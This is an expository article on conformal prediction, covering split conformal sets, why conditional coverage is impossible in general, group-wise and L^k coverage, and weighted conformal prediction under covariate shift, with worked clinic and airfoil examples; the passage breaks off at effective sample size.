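# Conditional coverage guarantees for conformal prediction under covariate shift, and what they cost to compute

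## Prediction sets, average coverage and covariate shift

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that turns a trained model's single answer into a set of answers, called a prediction set, which contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses. Suppose a model forecasts that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 12 mmHg. Conformal prediction adds a margin, so the doctor can tell the patient to expect a fall of between 7 and 17 mmHg. For a model that sorts images into categories, the prediction set is a short list of categories. The user sets the miscoverage rate α, the share of prediction sets allowed to miss the true answer. With α = 0.1, the sets should contain the true answer 90% of the time.

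The method assumes nothing about the model or the shape of the data's distribution, and its guarantee holds for small samples as well as large ones. A poor model makes the prediction sets wider but does not invalidate the coverage guarantee. The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the old ones. It is also an average over all cases, so coverage can still be too low for particular kinds of case.

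Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk, Vladimir Vapnik and Craig Saunders published the earliest papers on conformal prediction in 1998 and 1999, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026). Papadopoulos and colleagues added split conformal prediction, a variant that needs less computation, in 2002, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer collected the theory in a book in 2005. The method is called conformal because a candidate answer enters the prediction set if it conforms to the existing data.

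### Split conformal prediction

The procedure has five steps.

1. Divide the labelled examples into two parts. Train the model on one part and then leave the model alone. The other part, n examples, is the calibration data.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number saying how badly the answer y fits the model's prediction for the input x. For numerical answers the usual choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the prediction.
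3. Compute the score of every calibration example, using its true answer, and sort the scores.
4. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. For a new input x, return every answer y whose score s(x, y) is no larger than the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration errors. If that error is 5 mmHg, every patient's prediction interval is the forecast plus or minus 5 mmHg.

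If the calibration sample is too small, the prediction set is useless because it contains every possible answer. With eight examples and α = 0.1, k is 8.1 rounded up to 9, but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite by convention. A finite threshold requires at least 9 examples at α = 0.1 and at least 99 at α = 0.01.

Any score gives the same coverage, but the score determines the shape and size of the sets. The absolute error produces a band of constant width, which fits poorly if some inputs have much noisier answers than others. Dividing the error by an estimate of the noise at x gives intervals that widen where the noise is high. In classification, a common score is minus the probability that the model assigns to a label, so the set contains every label whose probability is above some cut-off. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of score the most important decision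 in applying the method.

Holding out calibration data leaves fewer examples for training the model. Full conformal prediction, the older form, avoids the split by refitting the model for every candidate answer, which usually takes far more computation.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of the sequence is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable but not independent, so exchangeability is the weaker assumption.

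Write S₁, …, Sₙ for the calibration scores, and Sₙ₊₁ for the score of the new input paired with its true answer, which nobody yet knows. The model's training used other data, so the score is a fixed function here, and exchangeable examples give exchangeable scores. Assume for the moment that no two scores are equal. The argument then takes three lines:

- The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest of S₁, …, Sₙ.
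- This happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores.
- By exchangeability Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks, so the probability is k/(n + 1).

Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, it follows that

1 − α ≤ k/(n + 1) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound still holds. The upper bound requires that scores have no ties or that ties are broken at random.

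For n = 99, the coverage is exactly 90/100. For n = 100, k is 91 and the coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. The "+ 1" in the formula for k counts the new example. Without it, the threshold would be the 90th smallest of the 100 scores, and the coverage would be 90/101, about 89.1%, slightly below the target. This error is tiny, but it grows when the threshold comes from a more flexible fit than a single number.

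The upper bound limits how far coverage can exceed the target, but it does not limit the width of the sets. A bad model will produce wide sets because its errors are large. In practice, the first step, keeping the calibration data out of training, needs the most care. A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so using scores from training examples would make the threshold too small.

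### Finding a threshold by minimising a loss

The threshold is a quantile. The 1 − α quantile of a list of scores is the value with a share 1 − α of the scores at or below it. Sorting finds this value, but so does minimising a suitable loss, and the second route generalises much further. The loss goes by the name of pinball loss. For a candidate threshold θ and a score S it equals

(1 − α)(S − θ) if S ≥ θ, and α(θ − S) if S < θ.

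With α = 0.1, a score above θ therefore costs nine times as much per unit of distance as a score below it.

An example with 100 scores and α = 0.1 shows why the minimum is a quantile. If 90 scores lie below θ and 10 above, raising θ by a small amount ε adds 0.1ε to the loss for each score below and saves 0.9ε for each score above. Both totals are 9ε, so θ is at the minimum. If 80 scores lay below and 20 above, raising θ would add 8ε and save 18ε, so the minimum would be at a larger θ. For a whole distribution of scores, the slope of the expected loss at θ is F(θ) − (1 − α), where F(θ) is the probability of a score at or below θ, so the slope is zero where F(θ) reaches 1 − α. A proof in *Colorful Pinball* (2025) starts from this slope formula. Sometimes a whole interval of values minimises the loss, as between the 90th and 91st of the 100 scores, and *Estimating conditional quantiles with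 the help of the pinball loss* (2011) proves in general that the set of exact minimisers is the set of quantiles. At α = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error and the minimiser is the median, a special case that *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) offers as a way to remember the general result.

Quantile regression replaces the single number θ by a function of the input, for instance a + bx, and chooses a and b to minimise the total pinball loss. The threshold can then be large where scores tend to be large and small elsewhere. Quantile regression alone gives no finite-sample guarantee. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) notes that its estimates approach the true quantiles as the data grow, under certain conditions, and adds conformal prediction to get a guarantee for finite samples. The method fits a lower and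 an upper quantile of the answer at each input, then scores each example by the signed distance of its true answer from this fitted interval, positive outside and negative inside. If the fitted interval for a patient is 7 to 17 and the conformal threshold is 2, the final interval is 5 to 19. If the threshold is −1, the interval shrinks to 8 to 16.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) point out in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* that split conformal prediction is itself a quantile regression in which the function is a constant and the data include the new example's score. Since that score is unknown, the method tries each candidate answer y. It adds the score s(x, y) to the n calibration scores, finds the constant that minimises the pinball loss over all n + 1, and keeps y if s(x, y) does not exceed that constant. The result is the set from the five steps above, up to a convention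 for choosing among equally good minimisers. The function need not be constant, and using a richer one is the natural way to ask for more than average coverage.

### What the probability averages over

The guarantee proved above is marginal coverage, P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is the new input, Y its true answer and C(X) the prediction set. The probability is over the random draw of the calibration sample, the new input and its answer. A patient who hears "between 7 and 17, with 95% confidence" probably takes it as a statement about similar patients, but marginal coverage is an average over all patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor whose intervals are right for 95% of all patients and for none of those under 25. The guarantee still holds if the under-25s are 5% of the doctor's patients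 and everyone else is always covered.

Conditional coverage, the property this patient had in mind, requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for each fixed input x. The probability is taken over only the answer and the calibration sample, so high coverage for one patient cannot offset low coverage for another. When inputs are continuous, no method can guarantee this for every distribution with sets of finite expected length.

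Group-conditional coverage is stronger than marginal coverage but weaker than full conditional coverage. It requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α for each group G on a list fixed in advance, such as age bands. If the groups do not overlap, we can run split conformal prediction separately in each one, using that group's own calibration examples to set its threshold. The rank argument applies unchanged within each group. This needs more labelled data, since each group must supply its own sample, and a group with fewer than nine calibration examples gets an infinite threshold at α = 0.1. Overlapping groups need a different method, because a patient who is both over 60 and diabetic could have two different thresholds. The guarantee is also only an average within each group, so coverage may still be poor for the over-80s even if it holds for the over-60s as a whole.

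Training-conditional coverage is the probability of covering a new case given the calibration sample the user has drawn. Marginal coverage averages over all the samples the user might have drawn, as Pournaderi (2026) puts it in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, but the user will apply the threshold from one sample to every future case. In *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, Bian and Barber (2022) find that some methods keep training-conditional coverage near the target for most samples, while others cannot be guaranteed to do so without further assumptions.

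Split conformal prediction is one of the methods whose coverage is guaranteed to be close to 1 − α for most calibration samples, provided the examples are independent draws from one distribution (exchangeability alone is not enough). When scores have no ties and (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, where n is the number of calibration examples, the coverage varies from sample to sample according to a Beta distribution with parameters (n + 1)(1 − α) and (n + 1)α. Its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with n = 99 and about 1 point with n = 999, so a user with 99 examples who asked for 90% coverage could easily get 87%. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) gives a simple general bound, which is that miscoverage is at most α + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))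 with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 99, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 22%, which is rather loose compared with the roughly 15% given by the Beta distribution. A user who wants protection against an unlucky sample can use either one to choose a smaller α at the start.

More calibration data reduces the chance variation in coverage from one calibration set to another, but it does not even out coverage across inputs. With a million calibration examples and a 90% target, split conformal prediction will have average coverage of almost exactly 90%, but it may still cover some group only 70% of the time for as long as it is in use.

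### When the mix of inputs changes

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur while the distribution of answers given an input stays the same. For example, a clinic undergoes covariate shift if it starts to receive older patients but patients of each kind respond to a drug as before. If the manufacturer changes the drug and patients respond differently, the change in responses is not covariate shift.

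Suppose that 80% of a clinic's patients are younger and 20% are older, and that older patients respond more variably. A single threshold for everyone then covers younger patients too often and older ones too rarely, say 95% and 70% of the time. Average coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, which meets the 90% target. If the share of older patients rises to 60%, average coverage falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.80. The error rate doubles, although the model, the threshold and how each group responds have not changed.

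The likelihood ratio w(x) measures such a change as how many times as often the input x occurs at test time as in the calibration data. In the clinic it is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for younger patients and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for older ones. It is finite only if every kind of input that can occur at test time could also occur in the calibration data. Coverage after the shift is the average of w(x) times the coverage at x, taken over the old mix of inputs. For the clinic, this again gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.70 = 80%.

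By this formula, if coverage were at least 90% at every input, no reweighting could bring the average below 90%, so conditional coverage would hold under every covariate shift. Group-conditional coverage still holds if the shift changes only the sizes of the groups, as in the clinic example, but may fail if it changes the mix of patients within a group. Marginal coverage is not guaranteed under covariate shift, because the proof requires the new score to be equally likely to hold each rank, and this is no longer true once the new score is not exchangeable with the calibration scores.

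Coverage can fall substantially on real measurements. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues used 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils, with five input variables. They fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the remaining half. They also built a shifted test set by resampling that half, favouring airfoils with low values of the first input variable (log frequency) and high values of the fifth (a thickness measure). Over 5,000 random splits, intervals built for 90% coverage contained on average 90.2% of the ordinary test points and 82.2% of the shifted ones. The researchers chose this shift themselves, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of what a typical deployment would see, but it came from changing only the mix of inputs, with every noise measurement left unaltered.

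A shift can also raise coverage. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates answers whose noise grows with the input, calibrates on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and tests on inputs concentrated at the low, less noisy end. Coverage rises from 90.0% to 94.6%, but the intervals are wider than necessary, extending 2.51 on either side when 2.13 would have been enough for 90% on the new mix. Whether coverage rises or falls depends on whether the shift moves inputs away from the regions that the threshold covers badly or towards them, which the marginal figure of 90% does not show.

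## Why exact coverage at every input is impossible

Conditional coverage would protect against every covariate shift, but no method can guarantee it for every data distribution unless its prediction sets are useless. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved versions of this result.

The theorem concerns inputs that are not atoms. An atom is an input value with a positive probability, such as "female, blood group A". A continuous measurement, such as body weight to unlimited precision, has no atoms. Suppose a method has conditional coverage of at least 1 − α for every distribution the data could come from. In Vovk's version, its prediction set for a numerical answer has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input that is not an atom. The expected length is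 therefore infinite. In classification, each label enters the set with probability at least 1 − α, however implausible it is for that input. With ten labels and α = 0.1, the sets contain at least nine labels on average.

This holds for every distribution without atoms, so the theorem also rules out methods that give narrow intervals on well-behaved data and very wide ones only on strange data.

### Why finite data cannot rule out a surprise

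Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Let P be the true distribution, x an input that is not an atom, and y any answer at all, say a fall in blood pressure of 500 mmHg. Build a second distribution P′ that usually draws from P but, with a tiny probability ε, returns exactly the pair (x, y):

P′ = (1 − ε) · P + ε · (point mass at (x, y)).

Under P′ the input x has positive probability, and its answer is always y. Conditional coverage under P′ therefore means that the set at x contains y with probability at least 1 − α. A sample of n examples from P′ includes the planted pair with probability at most nε, so the method almost always receives data that could equally have come from P. The set at x must therefore contain y with probability at least 1 − α − nε under P as well. With n = 1,000, ε = one in a million and α = 0.1, this is 89.9%. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the probability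 under P is at least 1 − α.

The argument works for every y, so the set at x contains each possible answer with probability at least 1 − α. In a window of answers of length a + b, the set therefore misses a length of at most α(a + b) on average. If the set's length is at most a, it misses at least b of the window. The probability that its length is at most a is therefore at most α(a + b)/b, which falls to α as b grows. This holds for every a, so the set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α.

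The figure 1 − α in the theorem cannot be raised if methods may randomize. Vovk points to a method that ignores the data, returns all possible answers with probability 1 − α and returns the empty set otherwise. This method has exact conditional coverage but is useless. In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) derive the impossibility differently, from classical testing theory. They use the fact that a prediction set consists of the answers that a statistical test does not reject.

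The theorem limits only what can be guaranteed, so split conformal prediction will still have close to 90% coverage for each patient if the model is good and the noise is the same for all patients. But a finite sample cannot establish that the noise is the same for all patients, so guaranteeing this coverage requires an assumption from outside the data.

### Coverage in every group above a minimum size

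A natural retreat is to give up on single inputs and ask for coverage in every group that is not too small. Barber and colleagues study this property, which they call approximate conditional coverage. It requires

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution and every group G with probability at least δ.

Any large enough set of inputs counts as a group. Setting δ = 1 gives marginal coverage, and requiring the property for all δ > 0 gives conditional coverage.

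Running an ordinary conformal method with miscoverage rate αδ instead of α achieves this trivially. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, αδ = 0.005, so the sets have 99.5% marginal coverage and miss the true outcome for about 5 of 1,000 patients. Even if all 5 misses fall in the same group of 100 patients, that group still has 95% coverage.

The trivial method widens the intervals. With Gaussian errors, going from 95% to 99.5% raises the half-width from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations, an increase of 43%. For groups as small as 1% of patients, it rises to 3.48. The increase is larger if extreme errors are more common. With double-exponential noise, for example, going from 95% to 99.5% widens the interval by 77%. The trivial method also needs at least 199 calibration examples for a finite threshold, compared with 19 for ordinary 95% sets.

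Barber and colleagues prove that no method does better in any useful sense. They first describe randomised variants of the trivial method. Choose a number c between 0 and 1, build sets with marginal coverage 1 − cαδ, and then keep each set with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα) or else return the empty set. Before the random step, coverage in every large enough group is at least 1 − cα, so afterwards it is at least 1 − α. Their theorem is that, when inputs have no atoms, every method with approximate conditional coverage has an expected length of at least

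the minimum over c in [0, 1] of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαδ),

where L(p) is the shortest average length that gives marginal coverage p to someone who knows the true distribution. In the Gaussian example the minimum is at c = 1, so the half-width of 2.81 is a floor, and randomisation does not help.

The floor is high because a group can be any set of inputs. In a large pool of patients with continuous measurements, no two patients have the same input, so a list of inputs can pick out any patients, including those with extreme answers. A sample of n + 1 patients from a big enough pool looks just like a sample from the full distribution, so Barber and colleagues can transfer the guarantee from groups of inputs to sets of input–answer pairs. Coverage must therefore be at least 1 − α in every set of pairs that has probability at least δ.

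Now consider the pairs that a fixed collection of prediction sets misses, and suppose they make up a share m of all pairs, with m no larger than δ. Add other pairs until the share is exactly δ. The miss rate inside this set is m/δ, which cannot exceed α, so m is at most αδ. This is the miscoverage rate of the trivial method. (If m were larger than δ, we could choose a set consisting only of misses.)

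The result also applies to covariate shift. If prediction sets have a marginal miscoverage rate of αδ, their miscoverage stays at or below α under any shift that makes no input more than 1/δ times as frequent, because the likelihood ratio can multiply the error rate by at most 1/δ. With δ = 0.1, this covers every shift with a likelihood ratio of up to 10. Restricting the distribution to one group of probability δ is itself such a shift, so the lower bound on length applies to any method that guarantees coverage under all of them.

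### A limited family of groups

Patients probably do not care about coverage in arbitrary collections of people. They care about coverage among people like themselves. Barber and colleagues therefore limit the requirement to a chosen family of groups, for example all balls (every group of patients within some distance of some centre) with probability at least δ. They give a version of split conformal prediction that works for any family:

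1. Keep each group that contains enough calibration examples. The cut-off is slightly below δn, where n is the number of calibration examples, so that a group with true probability δ rarely drops out by bad luck.
2. For each remaining group, compute a threshold from that group's own scores, at level 1 − α + 1/n. The extra 1/n pays for the small chance of dropping a group by mistake.
3. For a new input x, use the largest threshold among all the groups that contain x.

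With n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the method keeps a group if it has at least 63 calibration examples, and sets the group's threshold at roughly the 95.1% quantile of its scores. A patient who is both over 60 and diabetic gets the larger of the two groups' thresholds. If those are 6 mmHg for the over-60s and 9 mmHg for diabetics, the patient gets 9, while other patients over 60 may get 6. Giving some of the over-60s a larger threshold cannot lower coverage in that group.

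The guarantee holds for any family of groups, but the sets become wider as the family grows. If the family includes every possible group, one group consists of x and the roughly δn calibration examples with the largest scores. About αδn scores lie above the 1 − α quantile within that group, so that quantile is roughly the 1 − αδ quantile of all the scores. The construction then gives the same sets as the trivial method.

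The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how rich a family of groups is by the size of the largest set of points it can separate in every possible way, meaning that for each subset of the points, some group contains that subset and none of the other points. It is d + 1 for balls in d dimensions and for half-spaces, the groups of inputs on one side of a flat boundary. The negative result uses an "almost everywhere" version, which requires the family to separate almost all sets of that size rather than just one. The two versions agree for balls and half-spaces.

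If the almost-everywhere dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is now the number of all labelled examples, the floor is the same as for arbitrary groups. The proof uses n + 1 points inside the troublesome set and n + 1 outside it, which a family of this dimension can separate. This version of the theorem assumes that the guarantee holds for all exchangeable data. For guarantees that cover only independent draws, Barber and colleagues need a dimension much larger than n². For balls and half-spaces, the 2n + 2 condition becomes d ≥ 2n + 1. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so this condition holds for balls in pixel space with up to about 75,000 labelled images.

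If instead the VC dimension is far below δn/log²n, where n is the number of calibration examples, the construction gives close to the best intervals of its own form, which are those that someone who knew the true score quantiles in every group would put around the fitted model. Getting narrower intervals, close to the best of any kind, requires further assumptions, including that the noise has the same distribution at every input. This strongest result therefore applies where the problem is mildest, because a single threshold already works well when the noise distribution doesn't vary.

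With δ = 0.1, δn/log²n is about 12 for 10,000 calibration examples and about 520 for a million. These are rough guides, because the theorem also includes a constant of unspecified size. For balls with 10,000 examples, the theorem supports at most a few input variables, while the impossibility result starts at about 20,000. Neither theorem settles what is possible in between. Barber and colleagues also leave open how to compute the largest threshold efficiently, even for balls.

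### Dropping one assumption at a time

The impossibility theorem combines four conditions: inputs without atoms, finite length, no assumptions about the distribution, and a guarantee for finite samples.

If an input value occurs repeatedly (an atom), we can calibrate using only the examples with exactly that value, and Vovk notes that this gives narrow prediction sets once there are enough of them. Rounding continuous measurements creates atoms, but it helps only if the rounded values repeat often enough. Vovk suggests at least about 100 examples per category. Coarser rounding amounts to sorting inputs into bins and calibrating within each. Lei and Wasserman simulated this with 1,000 examples, one input variable and ten bins. The single-threshold band covered too often at low inputs and too rarely at high ones, whereas the binned band had about the right coverage throughout but a larger total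 area. Binning becomes impractical with many input variables, since ten bins for each of ten variables would make ten billion bins.

Dropping the finite-length condition doesn't help, because the sets this allows are usually infinite. When answers are bounded, as percentages are, the sets have finite length but are still very wide. Every value between 0 and 100 is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, so at α = 0.1 the average length is at least 90 points.

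**No assumptions about the distribution.** If the answer is a linear function of the inputs plus Gaussian noise of constant variance, the textbook least-squares prediction interval has exactly 1 − α coverage at every input, for any sample with more examples than coefficients. Tibshirani and colleagues explain that this works because the prediction error, divided by its estimated standard error, follows a known t-distribution whatever the true coefficients and variance are. The guarantee no longer holds if the assumptions are wrong. Lei and Wasserman fitted such a model to about 400 cars, predicting fuel consumption from horsepower after a suitable transformation. Overall coverage was close to the target of 90%, but the noise was uneven, so the band was too wide for weak engines and too narrow for powerful ones.

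Lei and Wasserman show that conditional coverage is attainable in the limit of infinite data if the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input. Their method uses bins that shrink as the sample grows. Under their smoothness conditions, coverage at every input approaches at least 1 − α and the prediction sets approach the shortest possible ones. Coverage within each bin holds for any sample size, even if those conditions fail.

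This approach converges slowly when there are many input variables. In a typical case with n data points and d input variables, the difference between the estimated and the ideal set shrinks at the rate (log n/n)^(1/(d+3)), and no method can improve on this rate under the same conditions. If we ignore the logarithm, halving the difference takes 16 times as much data with one input variable and about 8,000 times as much with ten. Lei and Wasserman call their bands unsuitable for high-dimensional problems.

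Another option is to keep all four conditions and weaken the coverage guarantee, for example by requiring it only for a chosen class of covariate shifts or over a neighbourhood of the test input.

### Limiting how unevenly the errors fall

Marginal coverage limits how many inputs can have high miscoverage. If the average miscoverage is 10%, at most half of all inputs can have miscoverage of 20% or more. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) develops bounds of this type. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) strengthens the coverage requirement to get a tighter bound.

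Let α(x) be the miscoverage at input x. Its L^k norm is the k-th root of the average of α(x)^k over all inputs. For k = 1 this is the marginal miscoverage. Larger values of k give more weight to inputs with high miscoverage, and as k grows the norm approaches the worst-case miscoverage. In the clinic with 5% miscoverage for the younger 80% of patients and 30% for the older 20%, the L¹ norm is 10% but the L² norm is 14%. A method with an L² norm of at most 10% could not have 30% miscoverage for the older patients.

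The L² norm of α(x) is hard to control because α(x)² is the probability that two independent answers at the same x both fall outside the set, and with continuous inputs the data contain only one answer for each x. Lee and Ren therefore replace α(x) with a weighted average of the miscoverage around a randomly chosen centre, with weights that fall off smoothly with distance. For k = 2, their method draws a random centre for each pair of calibration examples, then raises a single threshold until the weighted share of pairs in which both examples miss, plus a small correction, is at most α². This bounds the L² norm of the smoothed miscoverage in finite samples and for any distribution, apart from a weighting constant that the method estimates from the training inputs.

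With α = 0.1 and k = 2, the smoothed coverage is above 80% with probability at least 75% over the draw of the centre. With k = 3, that probability is at least 87.5%. The guarantee does not extend to single inputs, and if the weights spread over a very wide area, the smoothed coverage is the marginal coverage.

Higher k requires far more data, because the correction is at least about k/n and must be smaller than α^k. At α = 0.1, a finite threshold requires at least about 200 calibration examples for k = 2 and about 500,000 for k = 5, and more if the weights are narrow. Lee and Ren recommend k = 2 for this reason.

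Because the method has a single threshold, it also widens the sets at every input. One of Lee and Ren's simulations uses α = 0.2 and noise with standard deviation 1 for 80% of inputs and 5 for the other 20%. In a rough calculation that treats the model's predictions as exact and ignores the smoothing, split conformal prediction has a half-width of about 1.8, which covers 93% of the low-noise inputs and 28% of the high-noise ones. Reducing the L² norm to 20% takes a half-width of about 3.8, which raises coverage to nearly 100% for the low-noise inputs but only to about 55% for the high-noise ones.

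In the simulation, Lee and Ren's sets were wider than those of split conformal prediction and had lower miscoverage at most inputs. On data from 4,177 abalones, where the task was to predict the number of growth rings, their method kept the estimated smoothed miscoverage below the target in almost all cases, while split conformal prediction did not. Those estimates came from only 500 test animals, and Lee and Ren caution that they may be inaccurate. When they repeated the simulation with a score based on estimated quantiles, which already accounts for noise that varies with the input, split conformal prediction did about as well as their method, and the two gave similar sets.

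## Coverage under one known shift by reweighting

If the likelihood ratio is known, maintaining average coverage under a single covariate shift is much easier than guaranteeing coverage at every input. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this by weighting each calibration score by the likelihood ratio at its input. In the clinic whose share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%, each older patient in the calibration data gets a weight of 3 and each younger patient a weight of 0.5, so the weighted data have the same age mix as the new patients.

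### The weighted threshold

Let w be the likelihood ratio, X₁, …, Xₙ the calibration inputs and x the new input. The total weight is W = w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x). The method has four steps.

1. Compute the calibration scores as in split conformal prediction, and give the i-th score the normalised weight w(Xᵢ)/W.
2. Put the new input's own weight, w(x)/W, on a score of infinity, because its true score is unknown.
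3. Take as the threshold the smallest value that has a total weight of at least 1 − α at or below it.
4. Return every answer whose score is no larger than the threshold.

If every ratio is 1, this is split conformal prediction, and the weight at infinity corresponds to the "+ 1" in the formula for k. Without that weight, coverage can fall short. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) illustrates this with ten equally weighted examples and a 90% target, where the threshold would be the ninth smallest score and the coverage 9/11, or 82%. Multiplying every ratio by the same constant changes nothing, so the user needs to know the ratio only up to a constant.

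Suppose the clinic has 100 calibration patients, 80 younger with weight 0.5 and 20 older with weight 3, so their weights sum to 100. For a new older patient, W is 103, and α = 0.1 allows a weight of 10.3 above the threshold. Subtracting the patient's own weight of 3 leaves 7.3 for calibration scores. For a new younger patient, the same calculation leaves 9.55, so the threshold may be slightly smaller. The threshold therefore has to be recomputed for each new input, as *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out. With 10,000 calibration patients in the same proportions, the amounts left would be 997.3 and 999.55, and the two thresholds would be almost equal.

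### Why the weights restore coverage

After a shift, the new score is no longer equally likely to have each rank, but we can still calculate the probability of each rank.

Suppose we have the records of one younger and one older patient but do not know which patient is new. If the older patient is new, the probability density of the two records is their density before the shift multiplied by w(older) = 3. If the younger patient is new, the multiplier is w(younger) = 0.5. The odds are therefore 6 to 1 that the older patient is new, which is a probability of 6/7. The answers do not affect the odds, because the distribution of answers given an input is the same before and after the shift. This is where the proof uses the covariate shift assumption.

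The same reasoning applies to n + 1 examples. Given the examples without their order, each is the new one with probability equal to its normalised weight. The new score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores with known probabilities, and it lies at or below their weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Replacing the unknown new score with infinity cannot lower the quantile, and leaves it unchanged if the new score was already above it. The new score therefore exceeds the quantile after the replacement exactly when it did before.

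Tibshirani and colleagues call the underlying property weighted exchangeability. It holds when the joint density of the examples is a product of one weight function per example and a factor that does not depend on their order. Their theorem gives P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α for any score and any sample size, where X comes from the shifted distribution.

The theorem has no general matching upper bound. Coverage can exceed the target by as much as the largest normalised weight, which may be far more than 1/(n + 1). Li (2026), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, removes the excess by drawing one random number for each new input and using it to decide whether borderline answers enter the set, which makes coverage exactly 1 − α. Let f be the true density of answers given the input. Li also proves that scoring each answer by 1/f(y|x) gives the shortest sets on average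 among all methods that are valid for every weighted-exchangeable distribution with the same weights. The weights affect the threshold but not the best score. If f is only an estimate, coverage is still exact, but the sets may be longer than optimal.

### The guarantee is still an average

In the clinic, a single threshold covered 95% of younger and 70% of older patients. If the errors are Gaussian and the calibration sample is large, reweighting for the new mix raises the threshold by about 35%. Coverage rises to about 99% for younger patients and 84% for older ones, for an average of 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.90. Coverage for older patients, who are now the majority, is still below 90%.

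The guarantee also applies only to the shift that the weights describe. If the share of older patients rises again, to 90%, and the clinic keeps its threshold, average coverage falls to about 85.5%.

### The airfoil experiment with weights

In an airfoil experiment with a 90% coverage target, Tibshirani and colleagues set the likelihood ratio proportional to exp(−x₁ + x₅), where x₁ is the log frequency and x₅ the thickness measure. Intervals without weights covered 82.2% of the shifted test points, and intervals with the true weights covered 90.8% on average.

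Coverage varied more from split to split than it had without a shift. To find out why, the researchers ran the unweighted method on unshifted test data with a smaller calibration set, sized to match the information left in the weighted one. The spread was almost the same, so the loss of information accounts for the extra variation. The weighted intervals were longer than those from the smaller calibration set. The researchers expected this because they had fitted the regression to the old mix of airfoils.

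They then estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from shifted ones. Average coverage was 91.0% with both logistic regression and random forests. The test was easy because there were only five input variables and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. In about 2% of cases, the random forests gave an input a probability of 1 of coming from the shifted data, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers kept the estimated probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. Even so, the intervals from random forests were sometimes much longer than those from logistic regression.

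### Inputs that carry too much weight

If the new input's own normalised weight exceeds α, the prediction set contains every possible answer. Suppose the calibration weights sum to 100 and the new input has a weight of 12. Its normalised weight is 12/112, or 10.7%. The calibration scores account for the remaining 89.3%, so no finite threshold reaches the 90% required at α = 0.1.

The prediction set is infinite when w(x) is more than α/(1 − α) times the sum of the calibration weights. The likelihood ratio averages 1 over the calibration distribution, so this sum is about n. With 1,000 calibration examples, an input gets an infinite set if its ratio is above about 111 at α = 0.1, or above about 10 at α = 0.01. Inputs with high ratios have become more common, so the user will meet them often. An infinite set always covers the true answer, so if 5% of new inputs receive one, average coverage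 can be 90% with only 89.5% coverage for the other inputs.

Li's randomised method makes this jump more gradual. It returns every answer only about 7% of the time in the example with a weight of 12, and 48% of the time for a new input with a weight of 24.

A single calibration example with a large weight can also make prediction sets too large. If it has more than α of the total weight, the threshold cannot be below its score, even if that score is unusually high. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) describes this problem for survival data in which some patients leave the study before the event of interest. Patients with long observed times tend to have the largest weights, and covering them tends to make the intervals very wide, especially for small α.

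### Effective sample size

Even when no single weight is too large, uneven weights reduce how much the calibration data can tell us. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

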